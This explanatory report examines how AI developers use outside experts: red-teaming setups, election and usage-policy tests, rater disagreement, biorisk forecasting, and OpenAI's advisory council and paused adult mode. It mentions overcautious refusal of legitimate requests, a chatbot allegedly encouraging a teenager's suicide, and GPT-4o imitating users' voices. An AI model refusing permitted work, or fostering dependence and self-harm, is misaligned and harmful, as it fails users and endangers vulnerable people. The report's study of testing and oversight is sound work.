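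A fix to the system prompt only affects products that use that prompt. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 responded appropriately 69 percent of the time without a system prompt and 90 percent on Claude.ai, each with a margin of error of nine percentage points. Companies that build their own products on the model have to add similar instructions themselves, which Anthropic encourages.

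Changing a usage policy to fix one problem can create another in how the policy is enforced. Anthropic's enforcement tools include a version of Claude that compares users' prompts and the model's replies with the policy. If Anthropic changed the policy without updating this tool, it would keep enforcing the old rule. Anthropic says it regularly retrains the tool for this reason.

An outside expert can compare a reply with the written policy, but usually can't tell from the chat window whether a classifier flagged the conversation. The company's staff can look this up, but they may not know that a polling station has moved or that a piece of health advice is out of date. The experts and staff often need each other's knowledge to find the cause of a bad reply, so it is useful for them to meet after each round.

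### How OpenAI sets up external red teaming

OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains the choices that go into a red-teaming exercise.

OpenAI's own teams generally make the first choice of which areas to test, because they know the results of earlier tests and what the new model is likely to be able to do. Ideally, each area comes with a question, such as whether the model has become more overconfident in its medical answers. The outside experts can then narrow or widen the area.

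A company chooses testers based on the questions it wants answered. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people mattered more. Testers may be individual specialists, academic groups or firms that offer red teaming as a service. OpenAI also considers their languages, ages, education and where they live, since speakers of one language may notice a fault that others miss.

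The company also has to decide which version of the model the testers get. Each version has drawbacks.

| Version | What testers can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Its early capabilities, in time to influence training | The safety of the finished product, and abilities that later training brings out |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should | Protections that the company has yet to add |
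| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | How some of these protections work in practice | Possibly policy enforcement and the response to abuse |
| Released product | How the whole system works, including enforcement | The chance to find faults before the public does |

The choice of which version to test limits which causes of a bad reply the testers can find. With an early model, they can discover that the policy has no rule for some new ability. Only the released product is certain to include the full enforcement system, but by then people are already using it. A company that wants to check the rules, the model and the enforcement therefore needs to test more than once.

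OpenAI often lets testers explore as they choose when it wants to discover new risks, but it may specify the area, the kind of misuse and the format for reporting results when it wants to check a known risk. It typically tells testers what the model can do, which safeguards it has and how to record what they find.

What testers can learn also depends on the interface they use. A programming interface lets them run many prompts automatically, while the consumer product shows them what users will see. A specialised feedback platform can display several replies side by side, with set questions about each. This produces tidier data but gives testers less freedom to explore and find something unexpected.

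Testers usually record the prompt and reply, the type of problem, a severity rating and their reasons for it. Other people can then repeat the test, and anyone who disagrees with the rating can see which part of the reasoning they dispute.

OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers each finding and, if so, whether the reply violates it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. They say that OpenAI considers the results carefully, but they describe no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

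Testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when it should have used one of its preset voices. This was a product fault that could also help a fraudster. OpenAI used the red teaming data to develop safeguards and a test that detects departures from the preset voice.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts like the ones the testers had written. GPT-4 also classified whether the language model in front of the image generator refused prompts that violated the policy or rewrote them sufficiently. OpenAI could then repeat the test quickly and cheaply, without asking people to look at unpleasant material again.

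Ahmad and colleagues list six limits of external red teaming:

- The model may change after the exercise, so that the findings no longer describe it.
- Smaller organisations may not have the time and money to do it at scale.
- Testers have to think like attackers and read harmful material, which can hurt them psychologically. OpenAI recommends fair pay, informed consent and access to mental health support.
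- A newly discovered weakness can help others to misuse the model if it leaks.
- Testers get early access to a model, which may give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business.
- As models become more capable, testers need more expertise to judge how dangerous a reply is.

Automated testing can reduce some of this work, but it does little to reduce the need for experts. If a company uses a language model to generate a thousand chemistry questions, it still needs someone who can tell whether the answers are dangerous.

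Ahmad and colleagues also say that red teaming needs thresholds set externally and some way to hold companies accountable for the risks it finds. Without these, a company can decide that a serious fault found by an expert isn't enough to delay a launch.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports another election test, done before the American midterms, with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for help with civic engagement materials. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent.

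These results are good, but they can't rule out rare failures. A model that failed on 1 percent of such harmful requests would still handle all 300 correctly about one time in twenty. The models did worse in longer conversations. When simulated users tried to run covert influence campaigns step by step, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent.

The TurboVote banner also returned, and Anthropic planned a similar one for Brazil. Claude can now also search the web, which addresses the old problem of outdated knowledge more directly. Anthropic tested how often the models would search by asking more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings. Opus 4.7 searched 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95 percent. These figures don't measure how many answers were correct, because a search can return a poor source or the model can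 misread a good one.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes an integration, live in the United States by 20 October, that puts Democracy Works' information on registration, deadlines and voting locations into ChatGPT. Anthropic's banner, by contrast, appears in addition to Claude's ordinary answer, as Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* points out. ChatGPT users don't have to follow a link, but they depend on the model to pass the information on correctly.

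Anthropic's April account doesn't mention policy vulnerability testing or the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The three outside groups it names, the Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project, were reviewing how Claude handles freedom of expression more broadly. That review was still under way, and Anthropic reported no findings from it.

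The Opus 5 system card describes how Anthropic tests compliance with its usage policy. Single prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. For longer conversations, "internal policy experts" describe an imaginary user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Internal experts also review the transcripts. In a new election test, which runs twelve scenarios ten times each, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91 percent of conversations. It had declined every harmful request on the older single-prompt test, so the new test revealed weaknesses that the older one no longer could.

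According to the card, Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. The sections on harmful requests, child safety, mental health and elections don't name any outside policy experts or say how many Anthropic consulted. Outside advice may still have shaped these tests. For instance, the card cites the recommendations of eating disorder experts, but doesn't identify them or say whether they saw the model's replies.

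In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the practice on its Transparency Hub, but the entry was one sentence long and gave no partners, fields or results. Readers can therefore learn more about how outside experts tested the usage policy in 2024 than about their testing in 2026.

Developers disclose more about outside testing for the most severe risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the model's external evaluators. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes participant numbers from a biology exercise in a later Anthropic system card. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card*, a third-party summary, mentions targeted red teaming in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic could publish the same basic facts about its policy testing (the fields, the number of experts and the changes that followed) without revealing any harmful prompts,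 and its 2024 election account came close to doing so.

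## What should a developer do when the experts disagree?

Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI's October 2025 update agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. If two clinicians had rated each of the 1,814 replies and agreed on 74 percent, they would have disagreed on about 470. A developer that wants to train or test a model on such replies has to decide what to do with the disputed ones, and that decision depends on how much the experts really disagree and about what.

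### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater agreement is how often two or more experts give the same judgement on the same item. The raw percentage can mislead because raters sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two clinicians each label 80 percent of replies undesirable at random, without reading them. Both will say "undesirable" for 64 percent of the replies (0.8 × 0.8) and "desirable" for 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68 percent.

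Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI's post doesn't say how often its clinicians called a reply undesirable, so the base rates in this table are hypothetical.

| Share of replies each rater calls undesirable | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 74% | Kappa at 77% |
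|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The same 74 percent could therefore mean reasonable agreement or agreement little better than guessing. *MHSafeEval* (2026), for example, had two experts judge whether 100 counselling dialogues were harmful and compared their verdicts with a language model's. Raw agreement was 78 to 87 percent, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

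OpenAI calls its clinicians' reliability "fair" without naming a statistic or a scale, and the word's meaning depends on the scale. A kappa of 0.33 is "fair" on the scale used in *MHSafeEval*, but "fair" starts at 0.40 on another common reliability scale.

Kappa can fall even when the raters are as careful as before. When nearly all the replies are good, or nearly all are bad, chance agreement is high and a few disputes lower kappa sharply. A better model can therefore produce a lower kappa because it gives fewer bad replies. A developer can avoid this confusion by publishing the raw agreement, the kappa and how often each rater gave each verdict.

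### What the disagreement is about

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines why psychiatrists disagree. Three certified psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies from four models without knowing which model had written them. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, and the researchers regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

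The psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores for replies that might support suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from their mean, compared with 0.46 points for replies about attention deficit disorder. The difference is statistically significant, though small on a five-point scale.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and the third about whether the reply suited the user's culture and circumstances.

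Experts can disagree about a single reply for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose a user writes that everyone would be better off without them, and the model's reply opens with a crisis hotline number. One clinician approves and the other objects.

| Source of the disagreement | How the clinicians might differ | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One expects the user to call the number; the other expects the user to close the chat | More evidence |
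| Values | Both expect a few users to call and more to leave, but they weigh the two outcomes differently | An open choice by the company |
| Wording | The rule says to give the number "promptly", which one reads as the first line and the other as anywhere in the reply | Redrafting |
| The case itself | One pictures a teenager alone at night; the other pictures a widower who already sees a therapist | A finer taxonomy |

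The company can often find the source of a disagreement by asking the experts a few more questions. If two clinicians predict the same effect on the user but give different verdicts, more research into that effect won't help. If they agree once they know the user's age and circumstances, they were probably judging different cases.

Each remedy has limits. Evidence on suicide is slow to collect and hard to interpret, and one of the psychiatrists said the profession is only 54 percent accurate at predicting suicide risk. A finer taxonomy helps only if the model can distinguish the cases, and it often has as little information about the user as the clinicians do. If the experts disagree about values, hiring ten more psychiatrists would show how popular each view is among psychiatrists, but the company would still have to choose between the views.

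The disagreement over "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", the least reliable factor in the study, came from both a dispute about values and a badly specified question. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so this psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Their average scores were 2.1 and 3.8. A model trained on the midpoint, about 3, would learn a standard that neither psychiatrist held.

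Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion could resolve such cases, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. This is a good reason not to force the psychiatrists to agree on what a model ought to disclose. But the rubric could have covered only whether the reply included a reminder that it came from an AI, which any careful reader can check. The company could then decide whether to require the reminder and defend its decision, instead of leaving raters to make policy each time they scored a reply.

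Other studies suggest that clinicians can agree well with each other when they use a different rubric. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of the VERA-MH safety test, reliability among clinicians was about 0.77. Raters marked a chatbot down for specific faults, such as sharing suicide methods or diagnosing the user. The therapists in Judd and colleagues' study also agreed well on whether a reply gave a specific resource. The rubrics, conversations and raters differed between these studies, so the comparison can't show that clearer questions caused the better agreement. Experts who agree can still be wrong, especially if they all learned the same mistaken rule.

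The study of the three psychiatrists has limits too. All three trained in the United States. Each also rated every reply only once, so the researchers couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings were. Some of what looks like a difference in philosophy may be inconsistency within each psychiatrist's ratings.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they start rating and that developers keep the ratings from each approach separate. They also suggest that strong disagreement should trigger more conservative behaviour or human review. But it isn't always clear which behaviour is more conservative. As they acknowledge, sending every distressed user elsewhere can hurt people who have little other support. Human review is easier to justify, although a company can't do it for every conversation.

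### Forecasts of biological risk

Experts can also disagree widely about facts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

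The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, describes the participants. They included heads of molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the experts, 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78 percent had a doctorate. The median expert gave these estimates:

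| Scenario | Annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row combine company measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model past its restrictions) with a law that requires sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. No developer can reach the 0.4 percent alone, because it can't pass that law.

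The superforecasters' estimates were similar, but that isn't always the case. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that in an earlier forecasting tournament, the biorisk experts generally predicted higher catastrophic and extinction risks than the superforecasters did.

Medians don't show how far apart the individual experts are. The institute's summary gives confidence intervals, but these only measure how precisely the survey estimated the medians. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a follow-up survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Its question was slightly different because it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005 percent or less and a quarter answered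 1 percent or more. Even the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of up to 200.

When experts' estimates differ widely, a single summary figure depends heavily on how the developer combines them. Suppose three experts give 0.005, 0.3 and 1 percent. The median is 0.3 percent, the average is 0.44 percent, and the geometric mean, which is less affected by high answers, is 0.11 percent. A developer that reports one figure should say which method it used and show the range.

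Sometimes the developer doesn't need to settle the disagreement. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, an annual probability of 0.005 percent means five expected deaths a year, while a probability of 1 percent means 1,000. A cheap safeguard that would remove a large share of the risk may be worth having at either estimate. The disagreement matters most for expensive safeguards that only the higher estimate would justify.

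When the disagreement does matter, the company needs better evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available research and found that studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Since then, two tests have shown that experts can overestimate or underestimate AI. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

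The other test was a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median respondent in the follow-up survey predicted that 27 percent of the novices with access to language models would complete all three core tasks. In fact 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, about four people in the first group and five in the second completed the tasks, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

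Splitting an estimate into parts can show which evidence to look for. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) divided the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group into six quantities, including the number of people who could make a virus, the share who would try and the share the authorities would stop. Six experts and five superforecasters then gave their own values.

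Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people in both laboratory work and planning would raise the annual risk from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent for the higher figure. The reviewers' median for the same scenario was 0.6 percent, with a range of 0.1 to 3.3 percent. Most parts of the estimate are multiplied together, so a tenfold disagreement about one of them can cause a tenfold disagreement about the total. Two experts who differ only on how many people would try know that another laboratory trial won't resolve their disagreement.

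### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to combine expert opinions without a face-to-face debate. A coordinator sends the same questions to each expert, who answers separately and gives reasons. The coordinator then sends all the experts a summary of the answers and reasons, with names removed. The experts may revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much.

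When answers are anonymous, a junior nurse can contradict a famous professor more easily, and the professor can change her mind without embarrassment. In the crisis number example, the coordinator might learn in the first round that half the clinicians read "promptly" differently from the other half, and could then redraft the rule before the second. A clinician who knows of a relevant trial can also tell the others about it.

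The follow-up survey on biological risk resembled a Delphi exercise, although Parry and colleagues don't call it one. Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the middle half of the estimates covered a much narrower range.

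This suggests that feedback can reduce disagreement, but it doesn't show that feedback improves accuracy. The respondents had received new evidence as well as one another's opinions, so the survey can't separate the two effects. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. If the respondents had conferred before the trial and all adopted their median forecast for the novices with language models, they would have agreed on a figure five times too high.

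Jafari and colleagues raise a related objection to long calibration sessions. If experts talk until they share a view, their ratings may measure conformity instead of independent judgement. Anonymous rounds reduce the pressure from prominent colleagues, but people can still move towards the majority because it is the majority. A developer that uses anonymous rounds should therefore keep the first-round answers and report any group that still disagreed at the end, and its reasons.

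### Cooke's method

A Delphi exercise usually weights every expert equally. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these "seed" questions, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a range that should contain the truth, say, 90 percent of the time. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall outside a good expert's ranges about twice. If it falls outside eight times, the expert is overconfident.

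*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the two scores behind the weights. Calibration (*C*) measures how well an expert's stated probabilities match how often the expert is right. Informativeness (*I*) rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can include the truth by giving a range so wide that it is useless. In the basic version, expert *i* receives the weight

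*w*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ*I*ᵢ / (the sum of *C* × *I* over all the experts).

As *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains, the analyst can also set a minimum score and exclude everyone below it.

Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for informativeness, and another scores 0.1 and 2. Multiplying each expert's scores gives 0.5 and 0.2, so the first expert gets 71 percent of the weight and the second gets 29 percent. If the first puts the risk of an outbreak at 0.1 percent and the second at 1 percent, the combined estimate is 0.36 percent, compared with 0.55 percent for a simple average.

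The best-known evidence for the method is a comparison by Cooke and Goossens, described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), in which it beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But Cooke and Goossens judged the results with the same scores that set the weights, and on the same seed questions, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method works on new questions.

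The evidence from new questions is more mixed. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports a simulation with eight experts, 20 seed questions and 40 new ones. Weights based on performance gave errors 13 to 19 percent lower than equal weights. A version that tuned the weights for the best results on the seed questions gained little or nothing, and it put almost all the weight on one or two experts. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) tested a different way of weighting people by past performance, which made their combined forecasts of deaths better or worse depending on how the researchers filled in missing predictions.

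Finding enough seed questions is hard in practice. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites an argument that ten are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Few specialists would answer that many. Weighting experts equally often works about as well as weighting them by their answers to seed questions, and it is easier to explain to a sceptic.

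Parry and colleagues tried something similar by ranking their respondents on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for all respondents. Most of the disagreement remained, with the middle half of the 15 answers running from 0.01 to 0.725 percent.

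The method doesn't work at all for questions of value, because they have no answer key. One of the psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues interviewed said "there's no blood test for a good response," noting that even the ratings lacked an answer key.

### Publishing the disagreement

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), shows how a document can use comments from many organisations without requiring them to agree. Governments began the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit to summarise the science on advanced AI. External specialists first review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, to representatives of industry and civil society, and to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

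The report's named reviewers include about 30 civil society organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, and 18 companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers consider the reviewers' comments and use them "where appropriate". They have full discretion over the content, so a company can object to a passage but can't remove it. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the report.

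Bengio and colleagues record disagreement mainly as uncertainty in the text. For example, they write that AI progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. Their report includes a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or government. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so its writers avoid many disputes about values. The description of the review process doesn't mention a public log of comments or a way to record formal dissent. Readers can see who reviewed the draft and who made the final decisions, but apparently not which reviewer objected to which claim.

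If a developer publishes only the final rule, readers can't see whether the experts agreed on it or whether the company overruled half of them. OpenAI went further in its October post by admitting that clinicians disagreed and giving the range of agreement, but it didn't say what they disagreed about or how it chose between their views.

The report can list several possible forecasts, but a developer has to choose one rule because the model must do something when a user writes to it. The developer can publish a short note beside the rule to explain the choice. For example, it might write that clinicians disagreed about whether the model should remind distressed users that it is an AI, that it decided to require one reminder per conversation, and that it accepted the risk that the model would seem cold to some users. For biological risks, the company may have to leave out technical details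 that could help an attacker, but it can usually give the range of estimates and explain why it acted on one end of that range. Critics can quote these notes, and a clinician who disagrees with the rule can see whether the company missed her argument or considered it and chose otherwise.

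## What can an advisory council do when the company disagrees with it?

In January 2026, the members of OpenAI's outside advisory council all opposed one of the company's plans. The council had no power to bind the company, and OpenAI intended to go ahead anyway. By the end of March it had put the plan on hold, for reasons that may have had little to do with the council.

### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

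OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names eight members, most of them researchers in psychology, mental health or how people use technology. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), their role is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for all ages. Some of them had already helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message that tells parents their teenager may be in distress. OpenAI still makes the final decisions, and wrote in the announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

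By then the council had met once, to get to know the teams it would advise. The Ars Technica report *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* pointed out that the council had no suicide prevention expert.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* quotes his promise of "erotica for verified adults", originally due in December. Altman posted hours after OpenAI introduced the council and hadn't warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

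Adult mode would have ended a ban on erotica that OpenAI adopted in late 2021. Earlier that year, executives had noticed that much of the traffic from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on OpenAI's models, was sexual. The game sometimes steered players into scenes of violent sexual exploitation that they hadn't asked for. OpenAI's moderation tools couldn't distinguish ordinary erotica from descriptions of abuse, and employees also feared that erotica would crowd out other uses of the models.

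The Journal described this history and the dispute with the council in March 2026, in a story republished as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Council members had already expressed strong reservations about adult mode when they met OpenAI's representatives for an update in January and learned that the company was going ahead. They were "unanimous—and furious". They warned that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

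The Journal's account of the meeting relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The public therefore has the council's conclusions and one memorable phrase, but no written argument to compare with OpenAI's reply.

The launch had meanwhile slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March OpenAI postponed it again without giving a date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now" but still believed in treating adults like adults, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. On 26 March, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot amid rising safety and reputational concerns* (2026) reports that the company told the Financial Times it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before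 making any product decision.

The plan still had no launch date on 6 September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained in force.

In March, Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* still described the council as a group of eight. By June, OpenAI's page listed six members and no longer included Sara Johansen of Stanford University or Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford. The page doesn't explain the change, and their absence alone isn't evidence that either of them left over adult mode.

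### Why OpenAI stopped

News reports attribute the hold to staff, investors, advisers and technical problems. These pressures came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback*, a former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue contributed to their decision to leave. Internal documents seen by the Journal listed risks including compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drift towards more extreme content and the displacement of offline relationships. OpenAI's own staff had therefore identified one of the council's two main concerns.

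Futurism reported that Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products, had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. OpenAI later dismissed her over alleged sex discrimination, which she denies. The company says her departure was unrelated to any issue she raised.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The article suggests that their objection may have been decisive, but it gives no direct evidence that it mattered more than the others.

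OpenAI also had business reasons to pause adult mode. Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) links the pause to the company's wish to focus on core products. OpenAI abandoned its video generator Sora the same week and was preparing for a possible stock market listing. It might therefore have paused adult mode even if every adviser had approved.

OpenAI also faced technical problems. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content and had difficulty getting them to produce it reliably. When engineers used datasets that contained sexual material, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

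OpenAI's age prediction system, which was meant to keep minors out, at one point classified about 12 percent of them as adults, according to the Journal's sources. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults.

Reports differ on what the error rate measures. The Next Web puts it at about 10 percent and takes that to mean that one in ten users of any age could be misclassified. Suppose that 125 of every 1,000 users are minors, roughly the proportion if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. A 12 percent error rate among minors would classify 15 of them as adults. If the system also misclassified 10 percent of all users, it would make 100 mistakes, and the other 85 would be adults classified as minors. Both figures could be correct, but only the 12 percent figure measures the danger that the council warned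 about.

It is also unclear how much adult mode would have depended on age prediction. Business Today reports that users would probably have had to verify that they were over 18, while The Next Web describes a system that relied on prediction instead of firm identity checks. If every user had to prove their age, a minor misclassified as an adult would still face a second barrier. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system could be foolproof. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about performance. In August 2026, specialists complained that the company had published no false positive or false negative rates, according to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*.

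The evidence that the council contributed to OpenAI's hold on Adult Mode is mostly circumstantial. The council's objections became public in March, shortly before the hold, and may have added to investors' worries. OpenAI attributed the hold to the need for research on emotional attachments, a concern similar to the council's warning about dependence. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* lists the council's opposition alongside the other pressures.

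But the council's January objection didn't stop the plan at the time. AFP and Reuters, summarising the Financial Times, mention employees and investors but not the council. OpenAI could also have got the idea of studying attachment from its own staff, who had listed the same risk. The public evidence doesn't establish what OpenAI would have done if the council had approved of adult mode, so the council's own effect remains unclear.

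### The company's case

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. It has to defend the product in court, and in March it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths. Council members don't have that responsibility. If they could veto a launch, the company could blame them for a bad decision, and the people affected would have little power over a few part-time advisers they never chose.

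Advisers also see only part of the trade-off. OpenAI picked this council for its knowledge of well-being, and most members study mental health, child development or how technology affects them. They are well placed to notice the harm that erotic chats might do, but their work has less to do with the drawbacks of a ban, such as ChatGPT refusing to write a novelist's love scene. Some of OpenAI's staff worried that a ban on erotica rested on the same logic that companies had once used to ban LGBT content, a concern that a council on free expression might have raised first.

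The third argument is that adults should be able to choose for themselves. After the October announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". 404 Media quoted him as wanting boundaries like those society sets for R-rated films. Deciding how far to respect an adult's choice is a value judgment rather than a clinical one.

OpenAI had also narrowed the plan. ChatGPT would have produced erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video, and the company meant to keep blocking depictions of child sexual abuse and nonconsensual acts. It said it trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users and would monitor adult mode's long-term effects, good and bad.

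The weakness in this case is that OpenAI stood to gain from one of the answers. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) recalls an August 2025 interview in which Altman said he was proud that the company hadn't added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, his example of something that would increase growth or revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goal. Written erotica isn't the same as an avatar, so he didn't strictly contradict himself two months later. Still, he had described the temptation accurately, and it may lead a company to give adult freedom more weight than it otherwise would.

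### The advisers' case

The argument that adults should be free to choose doesn't cover children. If the age check lets many of them through, OpenAI gives adults more freedom by exposing children to a risk they can't consent to. The possible harm is severe. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after falling in love with a Character.AI chatbot and exchanging explicit messages with it. His mother alleged in a lawsuit that the chatbot had prompted him to do it, and Character.AI settled.

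The worry about dependence applies to adults as well, since someone who freely chooses a first erotic conversation may later find it hard to stop. The comparison with R-rated films leaves out what concerned the council, which is that a chatbot answers the user personally and is available at any time, while a film is the same for every viewer and ends after two hours.

OpenAI had accepted part of this reasoning when it trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment. An erotic mode could easily work against that training, though it doesn't have to encourage such attachment.

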